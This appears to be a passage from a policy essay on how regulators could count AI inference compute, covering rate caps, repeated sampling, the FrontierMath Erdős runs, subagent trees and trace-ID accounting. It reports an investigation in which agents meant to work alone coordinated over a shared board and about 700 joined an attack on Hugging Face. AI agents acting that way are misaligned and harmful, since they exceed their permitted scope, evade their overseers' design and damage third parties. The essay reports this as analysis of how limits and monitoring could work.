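A limit on total compute restricts how much work can go into a result, whereas a rate limit restricts how fast the work happens. The table compares three workloads on the 100-billion-parameter model, assuming that all the computation in each contributes to one output.

| Workload | Inference compute | Rate | Exceeds 1e27 FLOP in total? | Exceeds 1e20 FLOP/s? |
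|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent writing 50 tokens a second for a year | 3.2e20 FLOP | 1e13 FLOP/s | No | No |
| A very large cluster running for a year | 2.8e27 FLOP | 9e19 FLOP/s | Yes, after about four months | No |
| A burst lasting one minute | 1.2e22 FLOP | 2e20 FLOP/s | No | Yes |

The operator of the burst could comply by taking two minutes instead of one. A rate limit only delays work, so an agent can do an unlimited amount given enough time. Aguirre's caps would never affect the slow agent in the first row, but it would exceed the per-task limit of 2e16 FLOP used in earlier examples after 33 minutes and would have used 16,000 times that limit by the end of the year.

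That isn't necessarily a fault, because his rate limit has another purpose, which is to give people a better chance of supervising a system by preventing it from doing years of thinking overnight. An earlier revision of the essay capped the rate at 1e16 FLOP/s and training at 1e26 FLOP, and linked the rate cap to human speed. Aguirre estimated that a model comparable to GPT-4 needs 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s to process text as fast as a person. The 2025 version raised the training cap tenfold and the rate cap 10,000-fold. On his lower estimate of about 3e15 FLOP/s, the new rate cap allows about 33,000 copies of such a model to run at human speed.

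The true number of copies is probably much higher. The lower estimate uses a leaked figure of 560 trillion FLOP per token for GPT-4, which implies 280 trillion active parameters at two FLOP per parameter. With a model that large, the 2e25 FLOP used to train GPT-4 would have covered only about 12 billion tokens. 560 billion FLOP per token is far more plausible. With that correction, the cap allows a thousand times as many copies, about 33 million, which would be very hard for people to supervise.

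The 2023 version included a rule that would limit a system's speed based on the total computation behind it. Once that total passed a threshold, for example 1% of the training cap, the hardware would have to wait a minimum time before each further computation. The 2025 version also mentions metering, where a regulator or chip company licenses a fixed amount of inference, measured in time, FLOP or tokens, and the user needs new permission to continue once it runs out. Metering is closer to a per-task limit because it eventually stops even slow work, but the allowance belongs to a user and could cover many unrelated tasks.

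### Other rate limits and the problem of enforcement

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international control of AI and found a strict limit on processing speed in only two: Aguirre's and *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues for preventing human extinction from AI. *A Narrow Path* has the same total as Aguirre's proposal, 1e27 FLOP, but its speed limit of 1e19 FLOP/s is ten times lower. It requires licensing from 1e25 FLOP or 1e17 FLOP/s. Koopmanschap and Barten list the speeds as processing speeds without tying them to inference. Aguirre endorses *A Narrow Path* but thinks it needs more political will than his own proposal, since it would put all frontier development under one international body.

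Other plans restrict training or hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would cap total compute at 1e25 FLOP, with no cap on speed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the treaty that MIRI's team proposed, limits training but would keep current AI applications available. Hardware above its threshold of 16 H100s, about 1.6e16 FLOP/s, would be monitored but not banned. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines a much tighter cap, on the hardware that anyone may own and use. Its example of 5e15 FLOP/s would allow a person five H100s, which could still perform 1.6e23 FLOP in a year at full speed.

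There appears to be no published critique of Aguirre's causal definition, but Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of enforcement applies to his numbers. They find that satellites can reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A cluster at Aguirre's cap would be ten times that size. A cluster at his reporting threshold would draw about one megawatt and have the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel. In their tables, they list chip tracking as part of his plan but no measure for finding hidden facilities. He relies instead on hardware that needs regular permission from a remote "governor" once a cluster can reach 1e18 FLOP/s.

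His implementation plan also starts with machines. Developers register training runs above 1e25 FLOP, and the companies overseeing the chips report the chips' total computation to a national agency and later also to an international one. None of these steps assigns compute to an output. That would not be possible until the attested totals are available, and they depend on an accounting standard that nobody has written.

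Aguirre himself lists several drawbacks, including objections over privacy and the resemblance to nationalising computation. He also expects the limits to become less effective. Faster chips would bring ever smaller clusters under the rules, and better algorithms would yield more capability per FLOP. He cites a study in which the compute needed to reach a given level of image recognition performance fell 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, a regulator would have to lower the cap from 1e27 to about 1e25 within five years to hold capability steady.

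## Retries, parallel samples and discarded attempts

Software often attempts the same piece of work several times and returns one result. Counting the other attempts can multiply the compute total by ten in ordinary use and by a thousand in some experiments. Whether they should count depends on why the software tried again and on who or what picked the final answer.

### Four ways of trying again

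An automatic retry happens when a call fails and the software submits the same input again, usually without the user noticing. The connection may have dropped, or the output may have arrived in a format the program can't read. If an overloaded server rejects the call before running the model, the failed call uses almost no compute. If the answer is lost on its way back, the call has already used its full compute.

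When a user presses "regenerate", the software normally runs the model again on the same conversation, without the rejected answer. The new answer differs because the model picks each token partly at random.

A system can also draw many samples from the model, in parallel or one after another, and choose one before the user sees anything.

Finally, a model can abandon a line of reasoning within a single call. It might pursue one method of proof for 10,000 tokens, run into a contradiction and start again with another. The abandoned text stays in the context, so the rest of the output still depends on it.

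### How a system chooses among samples

In best-of-n sampling, the system submits the same prompt n times and collects n complete answers. A scoring model reads and scores each answer, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples reads 1,000 tokens, reasons for 10,000 and writes a 500-token answer, which takes 2.3e15 FLOP. A scoring model of the same size that reads the prompt and the visible answer adds 3e14 FLOP per answer, or 13%.

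Majority voting needs no scorer. The system extracts the final answer from each sample, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter, and returns the most common one. This only works when answers are short enough to match exactly.

With a checker, the system tests each sample and returns one that passes. The checker might run a program against a set of tests or verify a proof line by line. If the system draws its samples one at a time, it can stop as soon as one passes.

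Some products use parallel attempts without showing them to the user. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, described the Pro version as the same reasoning model with parallel computation added when it answers. In the same month, Google described Gemini 2.5 Deep Think as generating many ideas at once and sometimes combining them before it answers. Neither description gave the number of attempts, so a customer couldn't tell how many a reply had used.

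### Three counting rules

A limit could count the compute used for only the returned answer, for all samples drawn for one request, or for all attempts at one problem. The table applies each rule to the four cases, counting 2.3e15 FLOP per attempt and excluding compute used for scoring. In the last row, the model reads the prompt once, follows ten lines of reasoning of 10,000 tokens each, and writes one answer, for a total of 101,500 tokens.

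| Case | Returned answer only | All samples from one request | All attempts at one problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software retries once after losing a finished answer | 2.3e15 | 4.6e15 | 4.6e15 |
| User presses "regenerate" nine times | 2.3e15 | 2.3e15 for each of ten requests | 2.3e16 |
| System draws ten samples and returns one | 2.3e15 | 2.3e16 | 2.3e16 |
| Model abandons nine lines of reasoning in one call | 2.03e16 | 2.03e16 | 2.03e16 |

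Counting only the compute for the returned answer gives very different totals for similar work. A model that tries ten methods within one call exceeds the 2e16 FLOP limit used in earlier examples, while a system that tries ten methods in ten separate samples is counted at about a ninth of that limit. Developers could lower their count without reducing compute by moving the search from the call into the surrounding software.

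Counting all samples from one request together removes that incentive, but it treats a user's original prompt and nine presses of "regenerate" as ten separate tasks, since each press is a new instruction. A customer's program can exploit this by sending the same prompt ten times and choosing among the answers itself. The provider can detect identical prompts that arrive together, but a program could avoid detection by adding a few random words to each one.

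Counting all attempts at one problem together covers every row, but it requires a test for whether two attempts address the same problem. A user may reword a question, change a number in it or return a month later through a different provider. Two strangers may submit the same homework exercise. A drafter would probably have to restrict the count to one user and one period, and even then the provider would have to compare the content of people's requests.

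### When a discarded sample still matters

Aguirre's causal rule counts any computation that could have changed the output, which is a reason to include most discarded samples. Suppose a system takes seven samples, and four answer 12 while three answer 15. It returns the text of one sample that answered 12 and discards the rest. If any of the other three samples that answered 12 had answered 15 instead, the user would have received 15. The rule therefore counts those three samples, even though none of their text reached the user.

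The same is true of best-of-n sampling, where a losing sample would have become the output if it had scored higher. When a checker tests attempts in turn, an early failed attempt matters because the search would have ended there if it had passed.

A law could reasonably exempt an answer lost to a network fault, because no program or person read it and its content had no effect on what came next. The exemption would have to be narrow, or a developer could describe every rejected sample as an error. It would not cover an answer that software read and found malformed before retrying, because the content of that answer affected the result.

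Regenerated answers are harder to classify. The model runs again only because the user rejected the previous answer, but Aguirre exempts trials that a person discards. Generating ten answers and keeping the best therefore counts for less against the limit when a user chooses than when software does. That may suit a rule aimed at autonomous systems, but the output takes the same compute either way and may be equally good.

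### What repeated attempts gain

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When attempts are independent, the probability that k of them all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, so:

probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.3, all ten attempts fail with probability 0.7^10, or about 3%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 97%. In the example above, ten attempts take 2.3e16 FLOP. A rule that counts only the returned answer would count the same compute for this system as for one that makes a single attempt and succeeds 30% of the time.

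Running the attempts in parallel or in sequence changes the compute used but not the chance of success. If the system runs all ten in parallel, it uses the compute of ten attempts. If it runs them in sequence and stops when a checker accepts one, it needs 3.2 attempts on average, or 7.5e15 FLOP. Parallel attempts finish sooner but use more compute, so a limit on the whole request would give developers a reason to run attempts in sequence and accept slower answers.

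The limit's effect depends heavily on how hard the problem is. Eight attempts fit under 2e16 FLOP. If each attempt has a probability p = 0.3 of success, at least one of eight succeeds 94% of the time, compared with 97% for ten attempts. At p = 0.03, eight attempts produce a success only 22% of the time, and reaching 97% takes about 115 attempts, or 2.6e17 FLOP.

### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that the outcomes of repeated attempts are independent. Suppose a model always solves three problems out of ten and never solves the other seven. Its average success rate is 30%, but it still solves only three problems when given ten attempts at each.

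Real results usually fall between these extremes. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report on a set of very hard mathematics problems, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both. If every problem had been equally hard and the runs independent, the expected total would have been about 11. The comparison is a little rough because one run used the ChatGPT web application and the other used Epoch's own software. Each GPT-5 Pro attempt may also have contained several parallel attempts, so the arithmetic depends heavily on what counts as one attempt.

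The formula also gives only the probability that a good answer exists among the samples, and the system still has to identify that answer to return it. If the samples are essays and the system picks one at random, ten samples are no better than one. Majority voting can do worse than a single sample. If the right answer comes up 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, a large enough vote will almost always return the wrong one.

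An imperfect checker causes the most trouble on the hardest problems. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If 30% of attempts are correct, about 90% of the accepted answers are correct. If only one attempt in a thousand is correct, about 2% of the accepted answers are correct, because there are so many more wrong answers to check. Large numbers of samples therefore help most where checking is reliable and takes little compute. Ord likewise expects extra inference to help most with tasks whose solutions can be objectively verified, such as some kinds of mathematics and programming.

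### The FrontierMath Erdős attempts

Formal mathematics comes close to having a perfect checker. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. According to Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, the checker accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the required statement and makes no assumptions beyond Lean's standard ones.

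The official run gave each of five models one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, costing $218 and $247. The other four models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and various changes to the agent's setup. Across all attempts, the model solved five problems at a total cost of more than $220,000. Epoch doesn't treat the five as a benchmark score.

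| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

These attempts are far from independent draws with the same chance of success. The table covers 192 attempts at 61 problems, of which 14 succeeded. If each attempt had had the same 7% chance, about a dozen problems would have had at least one success, but the successes were concentrated in five. Some of the repeated successes used different arguments. Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74, after an examination they call superficial.

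Three failures are still weak evidence about any single problem, since with a 0.3 chance of success per attempt, three attempts in a row fail about a third of the time. Epoch would probably have missed the solutions to problems 548 and 571 if it had made only one attempt at each. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October 2026, five by GPT-6 Astra and 12 by others. OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month accounted for many of those 12.

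Some failed attempts may also have contained good mathematics. The model has to translate its whole argument into Lean, which can take more work than finding the argument. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, the ordinary proof was 18 pages long. A later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the paper could cite.

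The cost counted here depends heavily on the counting rule. The cheapest successful attempts at each of the five solved problems add up to about $1,600, and all 14 successes to about $4,600, or 2% of the $220,000 total. Counting per problem gives an average of about $3,200 for each of the 68 problems. Any rule that counts one problem at a time gives less than $220,000, because most of that money went on problems the model never solved. Announcing only the solved problems therefore leaves out most of the compute, even if every attempt at them is reported. Adamczewski and Bloom, building on a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, name undisclosed failures and undisclosed costs as two weaknesses of earlier announcements about AI and mathematics.

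More attempts also brought diminishing returns. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that a solution in the official run cost roughly $10,000. The three extra solutions cost more than $60,000 each, though Epoch wasn't trying to find them cheaply and spent part of the money on problems it had already solved.

The costs of individual attempts suggest when a limit per attempt would work. Four of the six successes on problem 74 cost less than $200, so an operator limited to $200 per attempt could restart after each failure and would probably succeed within a few tries. Every success on problems 1, 548 and 571 cost at least $363. On this small sample, those three problems seem to need a long attempt, which repeated short attempts would not replace.

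The official run also shows two difficulties with the count itself. First, Adamczewski and Bloom leave crashed attempts out of their tallies. This makes sense for measuring how often the model succeeds, but under a compute limit, ignoring a crash after 60 hours of work would leave out a lot of compute. Second, OpenAI hadn't yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so the software that enforced the budget used an older model's prices, which were about half as high. Attempts that the software stopped at $300 had actually cost $545 to $572. The model solved problem 1 in this run for $405, and Epoch later excluded the result. The agent had also planned its work around the incorrect budget display. The same work by the same model can therefore fall within a dollar limit or exceed it, depending on the price list used.

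### From 1,024 samples to one cheap answer

The best-known example of mass sampling dates from December 2024, when OpenAI had an early version of its o3 model tested on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for 100 puzzles kept out of public view, at two settings:

| Samples per puzzle | Score | Tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle |
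|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 335,000 | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 57 million | $4,560 |

The costs are estimates at $80 per million tokens, a price ARC Prize adopted a year later. Dividing tokens by samples gives about 56,000 tokens per sample at both settings, so the second setting used 170 times the compute by drawing more samples rather than longer ones. A rule that counts only the returned answer would have given both settings the same total.

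ARC Prize speculated that o3 searches through possible chains of reasoning, with backtracking, and that this explains why one puzzle can take tens of millions of tokens. The token counts suggest that the total is that high mostly because o3 generated many samples per puzzle. Any backtracking had to fit within a single sample of about 56,000 tokens, which is roughly half of what the 2e16 FLOP limit would allow on the 100-billion-parameter model.

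Ord said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that o3 had written as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve a task his ten-year-old child could do in a couple of minutes. His essay on thresholds uses the o3 results as evidence that developers are finding ways to increase inference compute by very large factors before performance levels off. Much of the increase for o3 came from repeated sampling.

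The cost of such a score then fell quickly. In 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the same benchmark at $0.52 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. That is nearly 9,000 times cheaper than o3 with 1,024 samples, for a higher score. A limit of $100 per puzzle would have stopped the larger o3 run but not the Gemini run.

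## Subagents and tool calls

An agent can divide work into parts and start other agents, called subagents, to do them, whereas ten samples drawn from one prompt all attempt the same work. Each subagent makes its own model calls and may use outside software such as search engines or code runners. A limit can apply to each agent separately or to everything the user's request set off, and the two totals can easily differ by a factor of ten.

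### How an agent starts subagents

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product that researches users' questions. A lead agent reads the question, makes a plan and writes an instruction for each subagent. The instruction gives an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and the boundaries of the job. Each subagent works in its own context window, so it doesn't have to process everything the other agents have read. It searches, judges the results, searches again and returns condensed findings. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether to start more subagents. Once the lead agent has enough material, a separate agent adds the citations.

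The lead agent also chooses how many subagents to start. Under Anthropic's guidance, a simple factual question needs one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls. A direct comparison might need two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research might need more than ten subagents. Early versions made mistakes such as starting 50 subagents for a simple question. So when a question arrives, neither the user nor Anthropic can know how much compute it will take.

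A task tree consists of a request and everything it sets off, including every model call, subagent and tool call. Each subagent has one parent, the agent that started it, and may start subagents of its own.

### One lead agent and ten subagents

Suppose a lead agent reads a 1,000-token question, writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, and then writes a 400-token instruction for each of ten subagents. Each subagent reads its instruction and 70,000 tokens of search results, writes 7,600 tokens of reasoning and search queries, and returns a 2,000-token report. The lead agent then reads the ten reports and writes a 5,000-token answer. All the agents run on the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, and each agent processes each token only once.

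| | Tokens read | Tokens written | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead agent | 21,000 | 19,000 | 8e15 |
| One subagent | 70,400 | 9,600 | 1.6e16 |
| Whole tree | 725,000 | 115,000 | 1.7e17 |

The limit of 2e16 FLOP from the earlier examples allows 100,000 tokens on this model. No single agent reaches that limit, but the whole tree uses 8.4 times as much.

If one agent did all the work, it wouldn't need the instructions or the reports, and it would process about 792,000 tokens. A limit per agent would stop it about an eighth of the way through. By splitting the job among subagents, the developer avoids the limit while using 6% more tokens. (The true compute might fall, because attention takes more compute in one very long context than in several short ones.)

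Subagents that start their own subagents widen the gap. If the lead agent starts ten subagents, each of those starts ten, and each of those starts ten more, the tree contains 1,111 agents. At 80,000 tokens each, they use 1.8e19 FLOP in total, nearly 900 times the limit, though no single agent exceeds it.

A limit on the tree has the opposite weakness, because it can add up work that has little in common. Suppose a company tells an agent to answer the day's 10,000 customer emails, and the agent starts one subagent per email. At 1,500 tokens each, the subagents use 3e18 FLOP, or 150 times the limit, although each reply takes no more compute than a short exchange. If the same customers had typed their questions into a chat window, each question would have been a separate request.

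Anthropic's example of a good job for subagents is finding all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Its multi-agent system divided the search and found the answers, while a single agent searching step by step failed. The work is large mainly because there are many companies. Ord was worried about a huge amount of inference concentrated on one important task, but the total inference used by a tree of agents doesn't show whether it went to one such task or to many small ones.

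A law could let operators count each item separately when no subagent's result affects another's. That would work for the emails. Research subagents may also work independently until the lead agent combines their reports, so the exemption would have to depend on whether the reports are combined at the end. An operator could then qualify by leaving that step to the user or to a second request.

A limit is also harder to enforce on a tree of agents because several of them draw on it at once. If 20,000 tokens remain and ten subagents each check the total before making a call of 10,000 tokens, all ten may go ahead and together exceed the limit by 80,000. To prevent this, the software has to reserve tokens before each call starts.

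### Token use in practice

In June 2025, Anthropic reported that its agents typically used about four times as many tokens as chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. The multi-agent systems therefore used nearly four times as many tokens as single agents.

These ratios don't show whether a typical research task would exceed a given limit, because the comparison gives no token count for a chat. If a chat is the short exchange of 1,500 tokens, a research task that uses 15 times as many takes 22,500, well under the limit of 100,000. If a chat is a conversation of 10,000 tokens, the research task takes 150,000 and exceeds the limit.

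The ratios also measure tokens rather than FLOP. In Anthropic's tests, the lead agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and the subagents on Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of these models, but the mix can greatly change the FLOP total. If the ten subagents in the example above ran on a model with 20 billion active parameters, the tree would still use 840,000 tokens but only 4e16 FLOP, about a quarter as much as before.

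Anthropic's performance results give a better reason to count the whole tree. Its multi-agent system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. On BrowseComp, which tests whether agents can find obscure information online, token use explained 80% of the variance in performance. Anthropic concluded that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help spend enough tokens on the problem. If that is right, a limit per agent does not cap the total token use that produces most of the gain.

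The evidence comes from Anthropic's description of its own product, and it mostly concerns search. Anthropic also found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 helped more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did. At the time, it thought most coding tasks had fewer parts that agents could work on in parallel.

### Passing an identifier from parent to child

Counting a tree of calls requires knowing which calls belong to it. Software engineers already link calls, mainly to find faults, and the open-source project OpenTelemetry publishes common formats for doing so. In these formats, a span is the record of one operation, and a trace is a set of connected spans.

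OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* describes how services link their work in one trace. When one service calls another, it sends a trace ID and the ID of its own span. The second service records its work under the same trace ID and lists the first service's span as the parent. The spans form one hierarchy even if they come from different services and data centres.

In the research example, the software would give the user's question a trace ID and record a span for the lead agent. It would record that span as the parent of the ten subagents' spans, and each subagent's span as the parent of its model calls and searches. A program could then add up the tokens from every span with that trace ID.

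OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists what to record for AI systems. It has separate labels for a chat call, a document retrieval, a tool call and the start of an agent's work, and fields for input and output tokens. According to Honeycomb, a software monitoring company, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code can already report the model, the tool and a conversation ID in this format. A conversation ID can't replace a trace ID because one conversation may contain many requests.

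The conventions would need work before a law could rely on them. OpenTelemetry still labels them "Development" and recommends the token fields but doesn't require them. The recording software identifies the provider from the information it has, so the name may be wrong when one company serves another's models. Operators can also choose to record only some traces, which may be enough to find a fault, and OpenTelemetry's format includes a flag for this. Enforcing a limit would require every trace.

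Under the conventions, an agent's span can have its own token total. If the model calls within it also have totals, a program that adds up every span will count the same tokens twice. In the ten-subagent example, it would report 1.68 million tokens instead of 840,000. A rule would have to specify that only the totals for model calls count.

A tree count doesn't require anyone to store what the agents wrote. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* warns that prompts and answers are likely to be large, and recommends storing them separately when they are sensitive. Identifiers and token counts take little space and reveal much less. Caparelli Piochi's poster proposes a more intrusive approach for high-risk uses, logging the full reasoning and letting auditors request it. It also says that nobody systematically retains reasoning spread across calls, model instances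 and tools.

### Where the link breaks

The first weak point is a call to another company. OpenTelemetry advises caution about both sending and accepting IDs, since an outgoing ID may reveal how a company's software works and an incoming one may be forged. A company may therefore remove IDs from the calls it sends and ignore those it receives. If the operator in the example ran each of the ten subagents on a different provider's copy of the model, each provider would record 1.6e16 FLOP, which is within the limit, and none would know about the other nine subagents. The operator could still add up the usage records, but a regulator would have to trust the operator to include all of them.

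An agent on the customer's own machine leaves even less evidence. Anyone can download an open model and run subagents on it, and no provider receives those calls. The customer's software can record them in the same format, but the records stay with the customer. Ansari treats local use as a limit on what any rule that depends on commercial providers can cover.

Queued work is a harder case because the link between jobs can be lost even when everyone is honest. If a lead agent saves a job at noon and another program picks it up at midnight, the second program often starts a new trace with no parent. Engineers can connect the two traces with a span link, which SigNoz's *Span Links* describes as a pointer between related spans that aren't parent and child. Monitoring tools such as Coralogix let an operator follow the links in either direction.

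A linked job may also have several origins. Suppose a nightly job uses 2e17 FLOP to read a million tokens of documents and answer 50 requests together. If the law assigns the full amount to each request, all 50 are at ten times the limit. If it divides the amount equally, each request gets 4e15 FLOP, which is under the limit. A span link records that the job and the requests are connected, but not how to divide the compute.

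All of this depends on the operator using the IDs as intended. An operator who wants a lower count can give each subagent a new trace ID, and a user can spread requests over many accounts. Ansari distinguishes the model's developer, the company that deploys the model, the user, and whoever builds the software around it. The software's builder usually decides which calls share an ID, so a regulator would probably need the builder's records as well as the provider's.

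### Which tool calls count as inference

A tool call may take almost no computation or far more than the agent that made it. A natural rule is to count that computation as inference only if the tool runs a trained model.

| Tool call | Does it belong in an inference count? | Who can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Database lookup | No | The database's operator |
| Web search | Only trained models that rank or summarise pages | The search company |
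| Code run | Only if the code runs a trained model | Whoever operates the machine |
| Physics simulation | No, unless a trained model does the calculation | Whoever operates the cluster |
| Call to another company's model | Yes | That company |
| Training run | No, but a separate count may be necessary | Whoever operates the chips |

Even when a tool's own compute isn't counted, calling it adds to the total, because the agent has to read what the tool returns. In the research example, search results account for 700,000 of the 840,000 tokens.

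The physics simulation is the most debatable entry. An hour-long simulation at 1e15 FLOP/s takes 3.6e18 FLOP, about 21 times the compute of the whole research tree. Leaving it out seems more sensible, although Aguirre's causal rule would include it. Engineers run such simulations without AI and face no limit, and it would be strange for AI law to cover the same calculation because an agent started it. However, excluding simulations can produce odd results. If the operator replaces the simulation with a trained model that approximates it using 1e15 FLOP, the model counts toward the limit even though it uses 1/3,600 of the compute.

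Training by an agent may fall outside both rules on inference and rules on training. Suppose an agent trains a model with one billion parameters on one billion tokens and uses it for the rest of the job. The training takes 6e18 FLOP, about 36 times as much as the research tree. It isn't inference, and it is more than a million times below the European training threshold. A legislature that cares about how much computation an agent can direct at one task would want to record this amount, even if it didn't count training toward the inference total.

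Compute is hardest to measure when a tool contains a model that the caller doesn't know about. An agent may ask a travel service for a route and receive 200 words. The service might have looked up a timetable, or it might have started another agent that used a million tokens. If the service doesn't accept the caller's trace ID or report its usage, the caller's records show one tool call with no token count.

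For the same reason, a law shouldn't exempt tool calls as a category. A developer can make a subagent available to the lead agent as a tool, so whether the records show a subagent or a tool call depends on how the developer wrote the software. With an exemption, the developer could run the ten research subagents as tool calls, and the count would fall from 1.7e17 FLOP to the 8e15 used by the lead agent.

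### Systems that combine several models

Some systems send one request to several models and combine their answers. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a "mixture of agents" that combined six openly available models. The method relies on the finding that a model often answers better when it is given another model's answer along with the prompt, even if the other model is weaker. The combined system beat OpenAI's GPT-4o at a lower inference cost on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test that approximates human preferences between answers. Each of the six models took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, and Harned found it unclear how training thresholds would apply to the combination.

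A limit on inference for the whole tree is easier to apply to such a system, because the operator can add up the models' calls without deciding whether they form a single model. Suppose six models with 20 billion active parameters each read a prompt of 1,000 tokens and write answers of 500. One of them then reads the prompt and all six answers and writes a final answer of 500 tokens. The system processes 13,500 tokens and uses 5.4e14 FLOP. That is nine times as many tokens as a short exchange on the 100-billion-parameter model but only 1.8 times as much compute, so a limit in tokens would penalise the system heavily for using small models. A limit in FLOP wouldn't, but the operator would need to know the active parameter count of every model involved.

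### Agents linked by messages

A task tree includes an agent only if another agent or a request started it. In July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents worked together without that kind of link. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated on OpenAI's premises and reported what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for a cybersecurity test and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 found a shared message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Around 700 of those agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

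OpenAI redacted some details about the length of the agents' transcripts. The table uses the illustrative assumption that OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and that each used 10 million tokens on the 100-billion-parameter model.

| What the limit adds up | Agents | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's work | 1 | 2e18 |
| Agents that joined the attack | 700 | 1.4e21 |
| Agents that used the message board | 1,200 | 2.4e21 |
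| All agents launched for the test | 20,000 | 4e22 |

Whether the count per tree matches the first row or the last depends on what the starting request is. If each test task is a separate request, every agent has its own tree, and the tree count misses the cooperation, as a count per agent does. If the starting request is OpenAI's decision to run the whole test, the tree includes all 20,000 agents, 94% of which never used the board. More sets of agents started on 10 and 11 July, so a drafter would also have to decide whether those launches belonged to the same request.

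The agents also assigned work to one another. METR sampled 30 runs at random, and in nine of them the agent had at some point received assignments that traced back to one coordinating agent. Those nine agents were in some respects the coordinator's subagents, but no parent ID linked them to it. A law could treat an agent as a subagent once it accepts an assignment by message. If the sample is representative, that rule would put about 360 of the 1,200 agents under this coordinator, though with a sample of 30 the true number could plausibly be between 200 and 580.

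That rule would also give some agents several parents. METR estimates that the coordinator sent only about 10% of all assignments while it was active, so an agent could take work from both the coordinator and other agents. The agent might also have spent a day on its own task before it received any assignment. A drafter would have to decide whether that earlier compute counts toward the coordinator's total, and how to divide the rest among the agents that assigned it work.

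Counting the communicating group avoids having to determine which agent started which, but someone still has to decide which agents belong to the group. METR distinguishes when an agent first found the board, first wrote to it and first joined the attack, and any of these could count as joining the group. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in, some perhaps only briefly. Agents also used other, less important boards. If any exchange of messages puts two agents in the same group, a single message could merge two groups of 600 agents into one group of 1,200. Agents from two companies would also become one group if they arranged a meeting by email.

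METR could answer some of these questions only after spending six days on site and using about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, largely to have AI agents analyse around 1,300 transcripts. That is roughly $300 per transcript, and METR describes those agents as often unreliable. A provider couldn't easily repeat this analysis while thousands of agents were still running, but OpenAI could count the agents it launched without reading any messages. A limit on everything an operator launches for one purpose would therefore be much easier to enforce than a limit on a communicating group. However, it would give 20,000 agents working alone the same total compute as 20,000 working together.

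## Cached context and work done before the request

The ten-subagent example assumed that each agent processes each token only once. In practice, an agent calls the model again at every turn, and each call needs the whole conversation so far. Whether the hardware processes the earlier text again depends on whether the provider saved the results of the previous call. The same question arises for summaries, search indexes and answers that software prepares before a request.

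### What a model stores when it reads

A language model passes each token through a series of layers, and in each layer it computes two lists of numbers for the token, called a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the earlier keys to calculate how relevant each earlier token is, then draws information from the values of the relevant ones. A token's keys and values depend only on the token and the text before it, so adding text at the end doesn't change them. A provider can therefore store them in a cache and reuse them.

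In prompt caching, as OpenAI describes it, the model processes the first request's prompt and the system saves the keys and values up to a chosen point. When another request arrives, the system looks for the longest saved stretch that matches the start of the new prompt, and the model processes only the rest. The match has to be exact, so if a program puts the current time at the top of every prompt, the model has to process everything after it again.

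These stored numbers take up a lot of memory. Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples has 80 layers and uses lists of 10,240 numbers. At two bytes per number, the keys and values take 3.3 megabytes per token, or 655 gigabytes for 200,000 tokens, which is more than eight H100 chips can hold. Many models shrink the cache several-fold, but providers still delete caches fairly quickly.

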